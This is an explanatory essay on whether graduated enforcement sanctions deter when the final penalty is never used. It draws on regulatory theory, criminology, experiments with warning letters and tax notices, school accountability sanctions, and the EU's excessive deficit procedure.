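# Do graduated sanctions deter when the final penalty is never used?

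## How a penalty that is never used could still deter

Graduated sanctions are penalties that an authority applies in order of severity, starting with something mild, such as a letter, and moving to something harsher if the offender does not change course. Agencies that regulate pollution, banking, broadcasting, workplace safety and tax work this way, as do some international bodies that supervise governments. A fixed series of these penalties is called an enforcement ladder, and its last step is the most severe, such as closing a factory or revoking a licence.

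Many regulators have a final penalty that they almost never use. In the 1980s, Australia's central bank had the power to take over banks, and the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could shut down a station by revoking its licence. The criminologist John Braithwaite reported in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990) that agencies with powers this strong hardly ever used them.

A record of no closures is hard to interpret. Firms may have feared closure and fixed problems early, in which case the penalty worked without being used, or they may have ignored the regulator's letters because they were sure it would never close them. A count of breaches would settle the question, but regulators often lack one. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) gives the example of fishing rules in England, where inspectors can check only a very small share of boats and landings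 and nobody can work out how many breaches they miss.

### What might make a target comply

A firm that stops breaking a rule after a warning may do so for several reasons. It may believe that the regulator might eventually impose the final penalty, which is the threat effect. It may instead want to escape the burdens of the earlier steps, such as bad publicity, higher borrowing costs, legal bills and lost management time. This is the procedure effect, and it does not depend on the firm believing that the final penalty might be used. Or the warning may have taught the firm that the rule exists, that the regulator has seen the breach, or how to correct it. This is the information effect, and it can occur even in a firm that fears no penalty.

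The threat effect depends on credibility, meaning how likely the target thinks the regulator is to impose the penalty. Tyler (2024) notes in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review of research on punishment and crime, that people's estimates of risk are often far from the true figure and influence their behavior more than the true figure does.

Researchers also distinguish specific deterrence, the effect of enforcement on those the regulator has already caught, from general deterrence, its effect on everyone the regulator might catch. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2014) applies the distinction to companies, where a fine on one factory may change what that factory and others do next. If no factory has ever been closed, neither group has an example to learn from, so the threat of closure can deter them only through what they imagine the regulator would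 do.

### The expected cost of staying in breach

A short formula shows how the threat effect and the procedure effect combine. Number the steps of the ladder from the bottom, and write L(k) for the loss that a firm expects if it stays in breach at step k:

L(k) = f(k) + p(k+1) × L(k+1)

Here f(k) is what step k itself costs the firm, and p(k+1) is the firm's estimate of the chance that the regulator will move it up to the next step. At the last step, L is just the cost of the penalty, because there is no further step. The firm complies if compliance costs less than L.

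Suppose compliance would cost a firm 10, in any unit of money. The firm faces a ladder of three sanctions, with a warning that costs it 1, a public finding of breach that costs 3, and closure, which costs 100. It puts the chance of each move up the ladder at one half. Calculated from the top down, L is 100 at closure, 3 + ½ × 100 = 53 at the public finding, and 1 + ½ × 53 = 27.5 at the warning. Since 27.5 is more than 10, the firm complies, and an outsider reading the regulator's files sees one warning letter and no closure.

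The table shows how much each step contributes to that figure, after allowing for the chance of reaching it, and then gives the results under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Warning | Public finding | Closure | L at the warning | Does the firm comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs, even chance of each move | 1 | 1.5 | 25 | 27.5 | Yes |
| Firm never believes in closure | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | No |
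| Firm never believes in closure, but the public finding costs 20 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 | Yes |
| Original costs, 15% chance of closure after a public finding | 1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 10 | Break-even |

In the first row, closure accounts for 25 of the 27.5, although the firm thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of being closed. Without that belief, the procedure would cost far too little to make the firm comply. When the public finding costs 20, perhaps because customers leave, the firm complies to avoid the procedure alone. In the last row, which uses the original costs, the firm complies if it believes the chance of closure is above 15%, so it can think closure quite unlikely and still find it cheaper to obey.

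The information effect has no separate term in the formula because it changes the numbers the firm puts in. A firm that doesn't believe it will be closed expects to lose 2.5 and will not spend 10 to avoid that loss. If it learns from the warning letter that a repair costing 2 would be enough, it makes the repair. A firm that thought it was unobserved may also raise its estimate of p after receiving a letter.

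The example makes the firm choose once, at the warning, between complying and holding out to the end. A real firm could instead ignore the warning and comply only if the public finding arrives, at an expected cost of no more than 1 + ½ × (3 + 10) = 7.5, which is less than 10. A credible final penalty may therefore bring compliance only at the step just before it, so a slow response to early warnings does not prove that the threat is empty.

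### Why a severe penalty may be hard to believe

Some penalties harm people besides the offender. Revoking a large electricity company's licence puts its customers' supply at risk, and a fine on a government that has borrowed too much adds to its deficit. Baldwin and Black suggest that threats to revoke a major utility's licence or remove a political party's official recognition may lack credibility because these sanctions are so severe.

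The target can work out in advance what the regulator would want to do if every milder sanction had been used and the breach continued. If closure would then do more harm to the regulator or the public than the breach does, the regulator has good reason not to impose it. The target expects this from the start and puts the chance of closure at or near zero, so the size of the penalty makes little or no difference.

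A harsher penalty can deter less than a milder one. If the cost of closure in the example doubles to 200, but the firm finds so drastic a step implausible and lowers its estimate of the probability of the final move from one half to one tenth, L at the warning falls from 27.5 to 12.5.

A regulator that deals with many firms may accept a loss on one closure for the sake of its effect on the rest, and firms that know this have reason to take the threat of closure seriously. Legislators can also limit officials' discretion. Baldwin and Black mention an American banking statute that sets out what the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the agency that insures bank deposits, should do when a bank's capital falls to particular levels. A regulator might also bluff. In 1990 Braithwaite asked how far a regulator could get on an image of invincibility with little to back it up, and left the question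 to future fieldwork. Judging by the 15% figure, a bluff may work even if it only leaves the firm in some doubt.

### The enforcement pyramid and the "benign big gun"

The best-known theory of how to arrange the steps is the enforcement pyramid. Braithwaite set it out in the 1990 article and then, with the American legal scholar Ian Ayres, in the book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The picture is of a ladder with a wide base and a narrow top, where the width of each layer stands for the share of enforcement activity at that level. Persuasion fills the base. Above it come warning letters, civil fines and criminal prosecution, and at the point stands the loss of the licence to do business. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up while the firm refuses to cooperate and comes down again when it gives way. (Some regulators also treat a firm's past breaches as a reason for harsher treatment,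 as Blundell and colleagues describe in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, a study of American air pollution.)

The case for this design starts with companies' different reasons for obeying the law. In Braithwaite's account, most companies obey most laws because they are laws, while some obey only when it pays. Companies in the second group can exploit a regulator that relies on persuasion alone. But a regulator that mostly punishes destroys the good will of the others, and its inspectors spend their time in court instead of inspecting.

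The political scientist John Scholz had reached a similar conclusion without relying on good will. He treated regulator and firm as self-interested players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate. In many such games a player does best with tit-for-tat. Under this strategy, the regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then retaliates, and forgives once the firm complies again.

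Braithwaite wanted several steps between persuasion and the top penalty to make the threat of that penalty credible. Some agencies have no effective power except to withdraw a licence, and firms know the public would not accept that for an ordinary offence. The formula supports his view. Suppose the regulator could only go from a warning straight to closure, and the firm puts the chance of that at 5%. L is then 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6, and the firm stays in breach. If the public finding is added in between, with an even chance of each move, L returns to 27.5. The firm finds each smaller move easier to believe, and together they raise its estimate of the chance of closure from 5% to 25%.

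Braithwaite and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian regulators by their enforcement habits and found one cluster of agencies that held enormous powers but dealt gently with everyone. He called them benign big guns. He then went further and suggested that the harsher the penalty at the top of a pyramid, the more of its business a regulator can settle by persuasion at the base. On that view, never needing to use a power is a sign of success.

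Braithwaite offered this as speculation and said the data could not show how well the 96 agencies were achieving their goals. An agency too close to its industry to punish anyone would have the same record as a successful big gun. The agencies in the cluster also hardly ever prosecuted anyone, so they were not visibly using the middle steps that the argument about credibility depends on.

### Objections to the pyramid

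In practice, officials often do not escalate. In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) observes that regulators have found gradual escalation hard to carry out in many respects. He suggests that officials liked the pyramid partly because it gave theoretical backing to the professional independence they wanted anyway. According to Baldwin and Black, an agency may lack the staff or legal powers for the next step, fear a political row or a hostile reaction from business, or doubt that the courts will support it. It may also hold back until it has evidence strong enough for the harshest measure. In all these situations, the regulator does not escalate even if the firm keeps refusing to comply.

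A defender of the pyramid can reply that firms need only believe the regulator would escalate. The obvious source of that belief is the regulator's past conduct. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a summary of a systematic review, the approach is likely to work better where an industry knows that the regulator follows through, and a reputation for softness is likely to undermine compliance. The review itself, *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), covers 24 cases, most of them involving some form of tit-for-tat. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, the outcome depended on how officials applied it or on other reforms of the time, or there was no clear difference. Half of the favourable findings give no figures. The cases also compare whole enforcement styles, so they cannot isolate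 the effect of a final penalty that is never used.

The objection that the last step may be too big to use is harder to answer, because Braithwaite had raised it against agencies with a single drastic sanction. His remedy was to add steps. Extra steps strengthen the threat effect only if the final step is still believable when the regulator reaches it. If it is not, only the burdens of the lower steps remain in the formula, and the ladder works, if at all, through the procedure effect. That may be enough for a regulator whose fines and public findings hurt offenders. But Baldwin and Black point out that courts in Britain often set fines too low to deter a calculating offender.

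They also describe settings where gradual escalation makes little sense. A regulator that guards against a catastrophe may have to start with severe sanctions. Inspectors and firms that rarely meet more than once have no time for tit-for-tat. When several agencies regulate the same field, a firm may not know whose demands to take seriously. Braithwaite's later work partly answers these objections. He still begins with negotiation, but then recommends more negotiation for well-meaning firms, deterrence for calculating ones, and the removal of a licence for incompetent or irrational ones.

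Experience in the Chinese province of Jiangsu suggests that the steps can also work in a different order. Officials there enforced a new energy-efficiency rule strictly at first and became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply. *Responsive regulation in practice* lists the case among the substantial successes. Strict enforcement at the start also showed firms that the requirements were in force and how to meet them, so part of the gain may have come from better information.

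A harsh final penalty can also do harm. Baldwin and Black warn that a constant threat of punishment may make voluntary compliance impossible. Braithwaite himself concedes in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014) that the evidence refutes the big-gun theory as a general theory. He draws on research into campaigns against governments by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that a violent wing made a nonviolent movement less effective. If the theory held for every kind of social action, the ability to escalate to arms should have helped.

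That retreat concerns movements that take up arms as the last step, which is quite different from a regulator closing a factory. Still, we can no longer assume that a more frightening final penalty always makes the lower steps work better. Braithwaite had already accepted a more ordinary limit in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* (2005), which discusses poorer countries. He wrote that the pyramid needs a big stick at its peak, and that big sticks are expensive and demand a great deal of the state.

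### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have long asked whether the likelihood of punishment or its harshness does more to prevent crime. This matters for graduated sanctions because the final penalty is usually very harsh and very unlikely. Tyler ranks likelihood first, speed second and harshness last, and adds that decades of research have found no evidence that the death penalty deters crime. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers from the research agency of the US Department of Justice, also says that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment.

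The criminologist Daniel Nagin argues in *Deterrence* (2017) that the certainty of arrest deters more than the severity of what follows. One reason is that arrest itself harms the suspect, who may lose a job, friends or standing whatever the court later decides. Nagin describes punishment as a series of stages, starting with arrest and then conviction given arrest, each with its own probability and its own harms. The formula for L has the same structure, and the informal harms of arrest correspond to f at an early step. What criminologists call the fear of arrest is therefore close to a procedure effect.

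The effect of a threat varies widely across the studies that Nagin finds most convincing. In Florida, the likely punishment for a crime rises sharply on an offender's eighteenth birthday, when the adult courts take over, yet researchers found no detectable drop in offending at that age. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun homicide. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened some repeat offenders with 25 years or more in prison, did have an apparent effect, as people with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one. Nagin concludes that adding to an already long sentence has little deterrent effect, possibly none.

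The strongest result in his set came from the mildest threat. In a randomised trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines, the imminent prospect of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive. The participants were already in the system, and the next step was close, nearly certain, and unpleasant without being extreme. A firm on an enforcement ladder is much more like these participants than like a burglar who wonders whether anyone will notice. Once a regulator has sent a warning, the firm knows it has been detected and is unsure only about what the regulator will do next. The criminological evidence suggests that a modest but certain next step will often deter more than a severe final one.

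Most of this research concerns individuals, and companies may calculate more carefully. Earnhart and Friesen studied how the likelihood and size of federal sanctions affected 508 large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001. They compared the solids each plant discharged in its wastewater with the amount its permit allowed. Where enforcement was strong, raising either the likelihood or the size of sanctions reduced pollution, and likelihood had the larger effect. Where enforcement was weak, raising either was associated with more pollution. They attribute this to small penalties weakening managers' own wish to obey the law without creating much fear in its place. They also found that likelihood and size reinforce each other, so severity matters, but a big penalty adds very little where firms do not expect sanctions.

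In the worked example, the tipping point was a 15% chance of closure, but Tyler cites a suggestion by the criminologist Raymond Paternoster that risks below about 30% have little or no influence on behaviour. If firms behave in the same way, they may treat a 15% chance as zero, and the arithmetic then overstates how much an unlikely final penalty deters.

### Observations that can tell the effects apart

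The most direct evidence comes from what people do after they learn that a threat is empty. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that at first reduced offences. Offending returned to its former level as the public gradually recognised that the risk of detection was still low. If compliance collapses after a regulator visibly declines to impose its final penalty, the threat was probably producing it, whereas if compliance holds up, the cause lies with the procedure or the information.

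A collapse needs careful interpretation, though, because the effects can depend on each other. Lenders may charge a firm more after a public finding because they fear closure. Once they stop expecting closure, credit becomes cheaper again, and the procedure effect shrinks along with the threat effect.

Targets who cannot receive the last step are another source of evidence. Some are exempt by law, and others are so important that everyone knows the regulator would never close them. If they get the same letters and publicity as everyone else and respond just as well, fear of the last step cannot explain their conduct, and it becomes a doubtful explanation for the others'. But exempt targets tend to differ in other ways, such as size or public ownership. The comparison is most convincing when the line between exempt and exposed targets is nearly arbitrary, as with the Florida offenders, whose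 likely punishment changed overnight while little else about them did.

The timing of a firm's response can also help show why it complied. A firm that lacked information should respond soon after the first notice, and a second notice with the same content should add little. A firm that dislikes the procedure should respond shortly before a costly step, such as the publication of the regulator's finding. A firm that fears the final penalty should be more likely to respond as that penalty gets closer. But because a firm can gain by waiting, a late response could reflect either the approaching penalty or the mounting cost of the case. The clearest sign of a threat effect is a change in behaviour when the chance of the final penalty changes for reasons outside the firm's own case, such as a court ruling that removes the regulator's power to impose it.

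## Experiments that separate the warning from the penalty

A warning usually comes with a penalty behind it, so it is hard to tell which one a firm is reacting to. Experimenters can separate the two by sending a message about a penalty to one randomly chosen group and not to another, while keeping the real chance of the penalty the same for both. Any difference in behaviour then comes from the message. Researchers have done this with regulators' letters and tax notices. In a related laboratory game, players face a real penalty but cannot see it. American school reforms came close to such an experiment by accident.

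### Hidden punishment in a laboratory game

The public-goods game is a standard laboratory test of cooperation. Each player does best by keeping money back, but the group does best if everyone contributes. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, ran it with 132 people from universities in the Boston area. A computer put them in groups of four and reshuffled the groups after every round. Each round, a player received 20 tokens, worth 3 cents apiece, and chose how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so contributing one token earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off.

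Players saw what the others in their group had contributed and could then punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the person punished. In some sessions players learned after every round how much they had lost to punishment, while in the others they learned only their total loss, after ten rounds.

Players who could not see the punishments contributed more in all ten rounds, giving 60 to 65% of their tokens against 35 to 45% in the sessions with visible punishment. After the tenth round, players in the hidden condition learned their totals and played ten more rounds under the same conditions, and their contributions followed much the same path. They kept contributing with no sign that anyone had punished them, presumably because they expected that somebody would.

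That expectation was correct. In the hidden sessions, between a quarter and almost half of the players punished someone in an average round. They also punished low contributors harder than players in the visible sessions did. A player who gave ten tokens less than the rest of the group lost about 6.6 tokens in the hidden condition and about 3 in the visible one. The threat was therefore real, but players learned of the punishments late. The hidden condition resembles a regulator that punishes regularly and keeps quiet about it, not one that never punishes.

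Fudenberg and Pathak designed the experiment mainly to find out why people pay to punish strangers. They included no condition without punishment, so the results do not show how much of the 60% came from fear. Only two of the six sessions, with 44 people, had visible punishment, and one of the four hidden sessions had contributions as low as those in the visible ones. The difference between hidden and visible sessions was also present in the first round, before anyone could have learned of a punishment, so it may partly reflect differences between the participants. The evidence that hiding the penalties did not reduce cooperation is much stronger than the evidence that it increased cooperation.

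### Letters with no new inspectors behind them

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires firms that renovate homes, childcare facilities or preschools built before 1978 to hold a certificate in lead-safe work, because old paint often contains lead and sanding it spreads poisonous dust. A firm without a certificate risks a fine of up to $40,576 per violation. But the agency inspects fewer than 0.5% of renovators a year, and in California only about 3% of contractors in the relevant trades held a certificate.

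Short, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Sending a Message*, worked with the EPA's regional office to find out whether a letter could make up for the missing inspectors. They drew a sample of 25,000 Californian contractors without a current certificate and divided it at random into five groups of 5,000. One group received nothing. The other four received letters on EPA stationery:

- The plain letter explained the rule and how to apply, and mentioned possible penalties without stressing them.
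- The inspection letter added that the EPA gives priority to inspecting firms without certificates, and that many of those it inspects end up paying penalties.
- The business letter added that Home Depot, a large chain of home-improvement shops, hires only certified contractors for this kind of work.
- The moral letter described what lead does to children and adults, and told contractors that the health of their community depended on them.

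The EPA posted the letters in early 2023 and counted new certificates until the middle of May, about four months later. It added no inspections.

| Letter | All firms | Never certified before | Certificate had lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Plain | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Inspection | 4.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Moral | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Business | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |

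The inspection letter produced 238 new certificates, against 11 in the group that received no letter. Short and colleagues conclude that a regulator can raise compliance by making enforcement seem more likely than it is. The table supports them, but the plain letter produced 200 certificates, more than four fifths of the inspection letter's gain over no letter. The difference between the two letters, 38 firms in 5,000, falls just short of significance on the usual test for two proportions.

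The inspection warning made a clear difference only among firms that had never held a certificate, where it raised the rate from 2.2% to 3.3%. Short and colleagues suggest that many of these firms had thought the EPA did not know about them, and that the letter corrected this belief. If so, part of the threat's apparent effect came from this new information.

The plain letter is harder to interpret. It told firms that the rule existed and how to comply, showed them that the EPA could find them, and mentioned penalties. No group received the instructions without the penalties, so the experiment cannot show how much of that 4.0% came from information and how much from fear. The inspection warning may also be stronger than the comparison with the plain letter suggests. The other two longer letters both did worse than the plain one, and if any extra paragraph distracts readers from the instructions,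 those two are the fairer comparison.

Even in the group that responded best, about 95% of firms still had no certificate after four months, although some of them may not have done work that the rule covers. Firms apply for the certificate online and vouch for their own training, and nobody checked whether the newly certified firms worked more safely. Most recipients were probably individuals and small businesses without regular legal advice. Short and colleagues note that large companies able to analyse their risks may respond differently to a threat backed by little enforcement. The letters also warned of an inspection and a fine, which are fairly early steps, and did not threaten to put contractors out of business.

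### Threats of a tax audit

Tax authorities have tried similar letters many times. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in Uruguay that sent letters to more than 20,000 firms and varied what each firm learned about the chance of an audit and the size of the penalties. Firms that received information about audits paid more tax, but their response did not follow the odds. In one part of the trial, firms told they faced a 25% chance of an audit and firms told 50% did not pay detectably different amounts.

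This fits poorly with the formula in the previous section, which predicts a bigger response to bigger odds. Bergolo and colleagues think that the mention of an audit frightens people, who then pay little attention to how likely it is. If they are right, an unlikely penalty can deter more than its expected cost would justify, and a regulator may gain little from making a moderately likely penalty much more likely.

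*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024), the most recent meta-analysis, puts the Uruguayan result in context by combining 73 randomised trials from about 40 countries. All the trials tested messages that left actual audit rates and fines unchanged. In the studies that reported the figure, about 25% of taxpayers who received no message complied. That rate is low because many trials dealt with people who had already missed a deadline.

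A neutral reminder raised the share of taxpayers who complied by 2.7 percentage points. Messages about audits or fines raised it by another 3.2 points, to about 31%. Appeals to duty, to the public services that taxes pay for, or to other taxpayers' honesty added only 1.4 points to the reminder's effect. Antinyan and Asatryan found that the difference between the threats and the moral appeals was statistically significant.

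These trials separate information from threat better than the lead-paint letters do, because tax reminders typically mention no penalty. The threat also accounts for a little over half of the gain, compared with less than a fifth among the Californian contractors. One likely reason is that nearly everyone knows taxes exist, while many contractors had perhaps never heard of the certificate. People learn more from a first warning about an obscure rule than from a warning about a familiar one, which mostly reminds them of the consequences.

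Messages raised compliance by 2.7 points more among people already late in paying than among taxpayers in general. Late payers are the closer match for a firm on an enforcement ladder. Visits in person raised compliance by about 2.6 points more than letters, which suggests that people take a threat more seriously when the authority has visibly spent money on delivering it. Both comparisons are between different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain the results.

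The true averages are probably smaller than these figures. Antinyan and Asatryan found that the least precise estimates leaned towards positive results, and that suspiciously many results only just reached statistical significance. Both patterns suggest that researchers and journals favoured trials that worked. They also cite a comparison in which trials run by governments' own behavioural units found about one sixth of the effect reported in trials published by academics, largely because of this kind of selection. In a summary for policymakers, Antinyan and Asatryan (2024) conclude that such messages complement ordinary enforcement but do not replace it.

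### Sanctions on schools

The letters test a single warning, whereas American school reforms imposed sanctions on schools in several steps. The law set a cut-off for each step, so researchers could compare schools that narrowly qualified for a sanction with schools that narrowly avoided it.

Florida began giving its public schools grades from A to F in 1999. A school that received an F faced bad publicity at once. If it received a second F within four years, its pupils could use publicly funded vouchers to attend private schools. The first F therefore combined a stigma with a threat. Scores in the F schools rose sharply, and the state credited the vouchers. In *Do Accountability and Voucher Threats Improve Low-Performing Schools?* (2006), the economists David Figlio and Cecilia Rouse tried to separate the effect of the threat from that of the stigma.

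Figlio and Rouse traced much of the rise to other causes. Changes in the mix of pupils explained most of the relative gain in reading. The gain in mathematics held up better, but on a second test with no consequences for the school, it was mostly limited to the year group whose results counted towards the school's grade. They also found some evidence that the stigma of a low grade had more effect than the prospect of vouchers. For *Feeling the Florida Heat?* (2013), Rouse, Hannaway and colleagues later surveyed Florida's schools over five years and found that those under pressure had changed how they taught. Those changes probably accounted for a significant part of the gains in test scores, so the schools were doing more than gaming the test.

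New York City first gave its schools letter grades in November 2007, without offering vouchers. In *Short-Run Impacts of Accountability on School Quality* (2010), Jonah Rockoff and Lesley Turner compared schools on either side of the grade cut-offs and found that a low grade raised English and mathematics scores within a few months. Vouchers were evidently not necessary for this improvement, but the city had attached other consequences to poor grades, so the result does not show that embarrassment alone is enough.

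Martin West and Paul Peterson's *The Efficacy of Choice Threats within School Accountability Systems* (2006) compared two labels that Florida schools could receive at the same time. The state's F grade, which carried the threat of vouchers, raised scores. The federal label for schools that missed their targets, which threatened only to let pupils move to other public schools, did not. This is some evidence that the voucher threat mattered. But an F is also a harsher public verdict than the federal label, so the stigma differed along with the threat. The Florida evidence as a whole does not show how much of the improvement came from the threat and how much from the stigma.

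The federal label came from the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002, which had more stages of sanctions than Florida's system. A school that received federal money for poor pupils and missed its targets for two years in a row had to offer them a transfer. If it kept missing the targets, it had to pay for tutoring, then accept corrective measures such as a new curriculum, and finally plan and carry out a restructuring, which could mean new management. Thomas Ahn and Jacob Vigdor estimated the effect of each stage separately with North Carolina data in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind's Accountability Sanctions on School Performance* (2014). They found suggestive signs of improvement in schools that had just entered the system and no significant effect from the middle stages. The largest gains came from the last stage, when schools were restructured and got new leaders.

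If schools feared restructuring, their scores should have risen in the middle stages. But schools reach those stages only by failing to improve earlier, so the ones left are the least able or least willing to respond. The number of schools also shrinks at each stage, which makes a modest effect harder to detect.

The gains at the last step do not show deterrence either. They came from schools where the authorities had imposed the sanction, and the change of leadership probably caused them. A regulator that never uses its last step gives up such gains. If Ahn and Vigdor's result applies elsewhere, the loss falls mainly on the worst cases, which neither warnings nor the middle steps have improved.

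### When recipients learn that nothing follows

The letter trials do not show what happens when people defy a warning and then find that no penalty follows. *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* (Sousa, 2010) comes closer, using a public-goods game with 96 people at the University of Nottingham, in groups that stayed together for ten rounds. The players could punish each other as before, but in some sessions a numbered ball drawn from a cage decided whether their punishments took effect. Everyone knew the chance of this, which was 100% in one condition, 80% in another and 20% in the third. When the draw cancelled the punishments, nobody learned who would have lost money.

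When punishment was certain, contributions started at about half of the players' money and rose. When it had an 80% chance of taking effect, they soon rose too. In the 20% condition, the median contribution began higher than in the 80% condition but fell from the second round onwards. Players in the 20% condition were still angry with people who contributed little, and in the middle rounds they tried to punish them harder than players in the other conditions did, but most of those punishments never took effect.

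The weak threat failed because no punishment allowed by the rules was large enough to make up for the low odds. A player who contributes nothing instead of all 20 tokens gains 12 tokens, and each punishment point that takes effect costs 3. If punishment is certain, more than 4 points make holding back a loss. At an 80% chance it takes more than 5 points, and at 20% more than 20. But the rules did not let punishment push a player's income for the round below zero, and someone who contributed nothing could earn at most 44 tokens. The expected loss at 20% could therefore never exceed 8.8 tokens, which is less than the 12 gained.

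The players could have worked this out before the first round, yet they began by contributing a fair amount and gave less as the game went on. They seem to have been learning that the threat was weak, but they may simply have started out generous and become disappointed. Sousa had no condition without punishment that could separate these explanations. Sousa mentions an earlier single-round experiment in which uncertain punishment made no significant difference. That fits the idea that players need experience to learn that a threat is weak, although only eight groups played in each of Sousa's conditions.

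Together with the Boston experiment, this result suggests that hiding punishments weakens a threat less than making them rare. Players kept contributing when they could not see punishments but had good reason to expect them, and contributed less and less when they knew that punishment would be rare. Firms are usually somewhere in between, because they have to guess the odds of punishment from what happens to them and their competitors.

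There is weak evidence of the same decline in the tax trials. Antinyan and Asatryan found that effects measured more than two months after the message were about 1.4 percentage points smaller than effects measured sooner. The difference was only marginally significant, and was not significant after they controlled for other features of the trials. Such a decline could occur even if taxpayers hadn't decided the threat was empty, because people who receive no letter often pay eventually, which shrinks the letter's apparent effect.

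In the lead-paint trial, three quarters of the new certificates came in the first month, and counting stopped after four months. The inspection warning added nothing among firms whose certificates had lapsed. Short and colleagues suggest that these firms may have known from experience how rare inspections are, or may have needed only a reminder. They also warn that the effect on the other firms may wear off once those firms notice that nobody inspects them.

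A single warning can therefore raise compliance without any new enforcement, most clearly among people who did not know the rule or thought nobody had noticed them. This does not show that a second warning would work. EPA staff have expressed interest in repeating the trial in other states, but contractors there would be receiving the warning for the first time. A better test would be to write again to the Californian firms that ignored the first letter and were never inspected.

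## European budget rules and the fines no government has paid

Since the 1990s, the European Union has had an enforcement procedure with escalating steps for governments that borrow too much. The last step is a fine, which no government had paid by the start of December 2026. The steps are public and budget figures go back decades, so researchers can compare governments that were under the procedure with governments that were not. The main weakness of this evidence is that they cannot choose at random which countries go under the procedure, whereas the EPA could choose at random which contractors got its letters.

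### How the procedure works

The rules date from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which prepared the way for the euro. Countries that share a currency have reason to worry about each other's borrowing, because one government's debt crisis can push up interest rates elsewhere or lead to demands for a bailout. The treaty set limits of 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) for a government's yearly deficit and 60% of GDP for its debt, though the deficit limit has mattered far more in practice. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added detail to these rules.

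A government that breaks the limit enters the excessive deficit procedure:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a report if a country's deficit exceeds 3% or looks likely to. It considers whether the excess is small, temporary or the result of exceptional events.
2. The Council, which for this purpose consists of the member states' finance ministers, decides whether the deficit is excessive.
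3. The Council sends the government a recommendation, which sets out how much it must improve its budget and by when.
4. If the government does too little, the Commission can ask the Council to find that it has taken no effective action.
5. Governments in the euro area then face financial sanctions.

Members outside the euro go through the first four steps, but the EU cannot fine them. It can suspend any member's payments from the Cohesion Fund, which supports projects in poorer countries. The United Kingdom was exempt from such suspensions while it was a member.

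De Jong and Gilbert (2018), in *Fiscal discipline in EMU*, describe how the sanctions worked before the latest reform. A euro-area government first had to make an interest-free deposit of 0.2% of GDP plus a tenth of the gap between its deficit and the 3% limit, up to 0.5% of GDP. If the government still did not comply, the deposit became a fine. A country with a deficit of 5% would have lost 0.4% of its GDP.

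The April 2024 reform reduced the fines to at most 0.05% of GDP, payable every six months until the government acts. The smaller threat may be easier to believe. According to Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, the reform kept the procedure as the main enforcement tool and left open how officials would apply it.

### The ministers' retreat in 2003 and the Commission's in 2016

In 2003, France and Germany both had deficits above 3% and were already under the procedure. In November, the Commission asked the Council to move them closer to a fine. The two governments lobbied the other finance ministers, who rejected the request and put both procedures on hold. The Commission took the Council to the European Court of Justice, which in July 2004 annulled the decision to suspend the procedures but did not hold that the ministers had to adopt the Commission's recommendations. In 2005, governments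 revised the pact to make it more flexible.

A further reform in 2011, after the euro debt crisis began, changed the voting rules to make sanctions more likely. A fine that the Commission recommends now passes unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it, so ministers can no longer block a fine just by failing to agree.

Spain and Portugal were the first serious test of the new rule. In July 2016, the Council found that neither had taken effective action. The Commission then had to decide whether to recommend a fine, and on 27 July it announced that it would not. As auf dem Brinke pointed out in *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine* (2016), these would have been the first fines in the procedure's history. The reform had made it harder for ministers to block a fine, but the Commission could still decline to ask for one.

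Commentators declared the procedure dead after France and Germany escaped the fine, and again after Spain and Portugal did, as De Jong recalls in *Fiscal policy in the European Economic and Monetary Union* (2019). If fear of the fine had been keeping deficits down, we would expect governments to have loosened their budgets after each case.

### How far governments follow the recommendations

De Jong and Gilbert collected every recommendation that euro-area governments received up to 2017. There were 22 procedures with 88 yearly targets, most of them for an improvement of 0.5% to 1% of GDP. They compared each target with the change in the country's structural balance, which is the budget balance without the effects of booms, recessions and one-off items. They also controlled for the state of the economy, past deficits, debt and planned elections.

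In countries that had not received a bailout, each extra 1% of GDP in budget improvement that the Council recommended went with an improvement of almost 1% of GDP in the Commission's spring forecast for the year concerned. In the figures published after the year ended, the improvement was about 0.8%. Governments therefore delivered most of what the Council asked for, though less than they had planned.

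Other versions of this estimate are lower. De Jong and Gilbert's 2020 article of the same title gives a figure of 0.6 to 0.7 for actual improvement. Franchino (2024), in *International oversight of fiscal discipline*, cites 0.51 from that article. This figure is probably lower because it covers more countries, since Franchino describes it as a result for the EU, while the main estimates cover only the euro area. In the working paper, including the whole EU lowered the estimate from 0.87 to 0.67 in otherwise similar calculations. The same proportional drop from 0.65, the midpoint of the article's range, would give 0.50.

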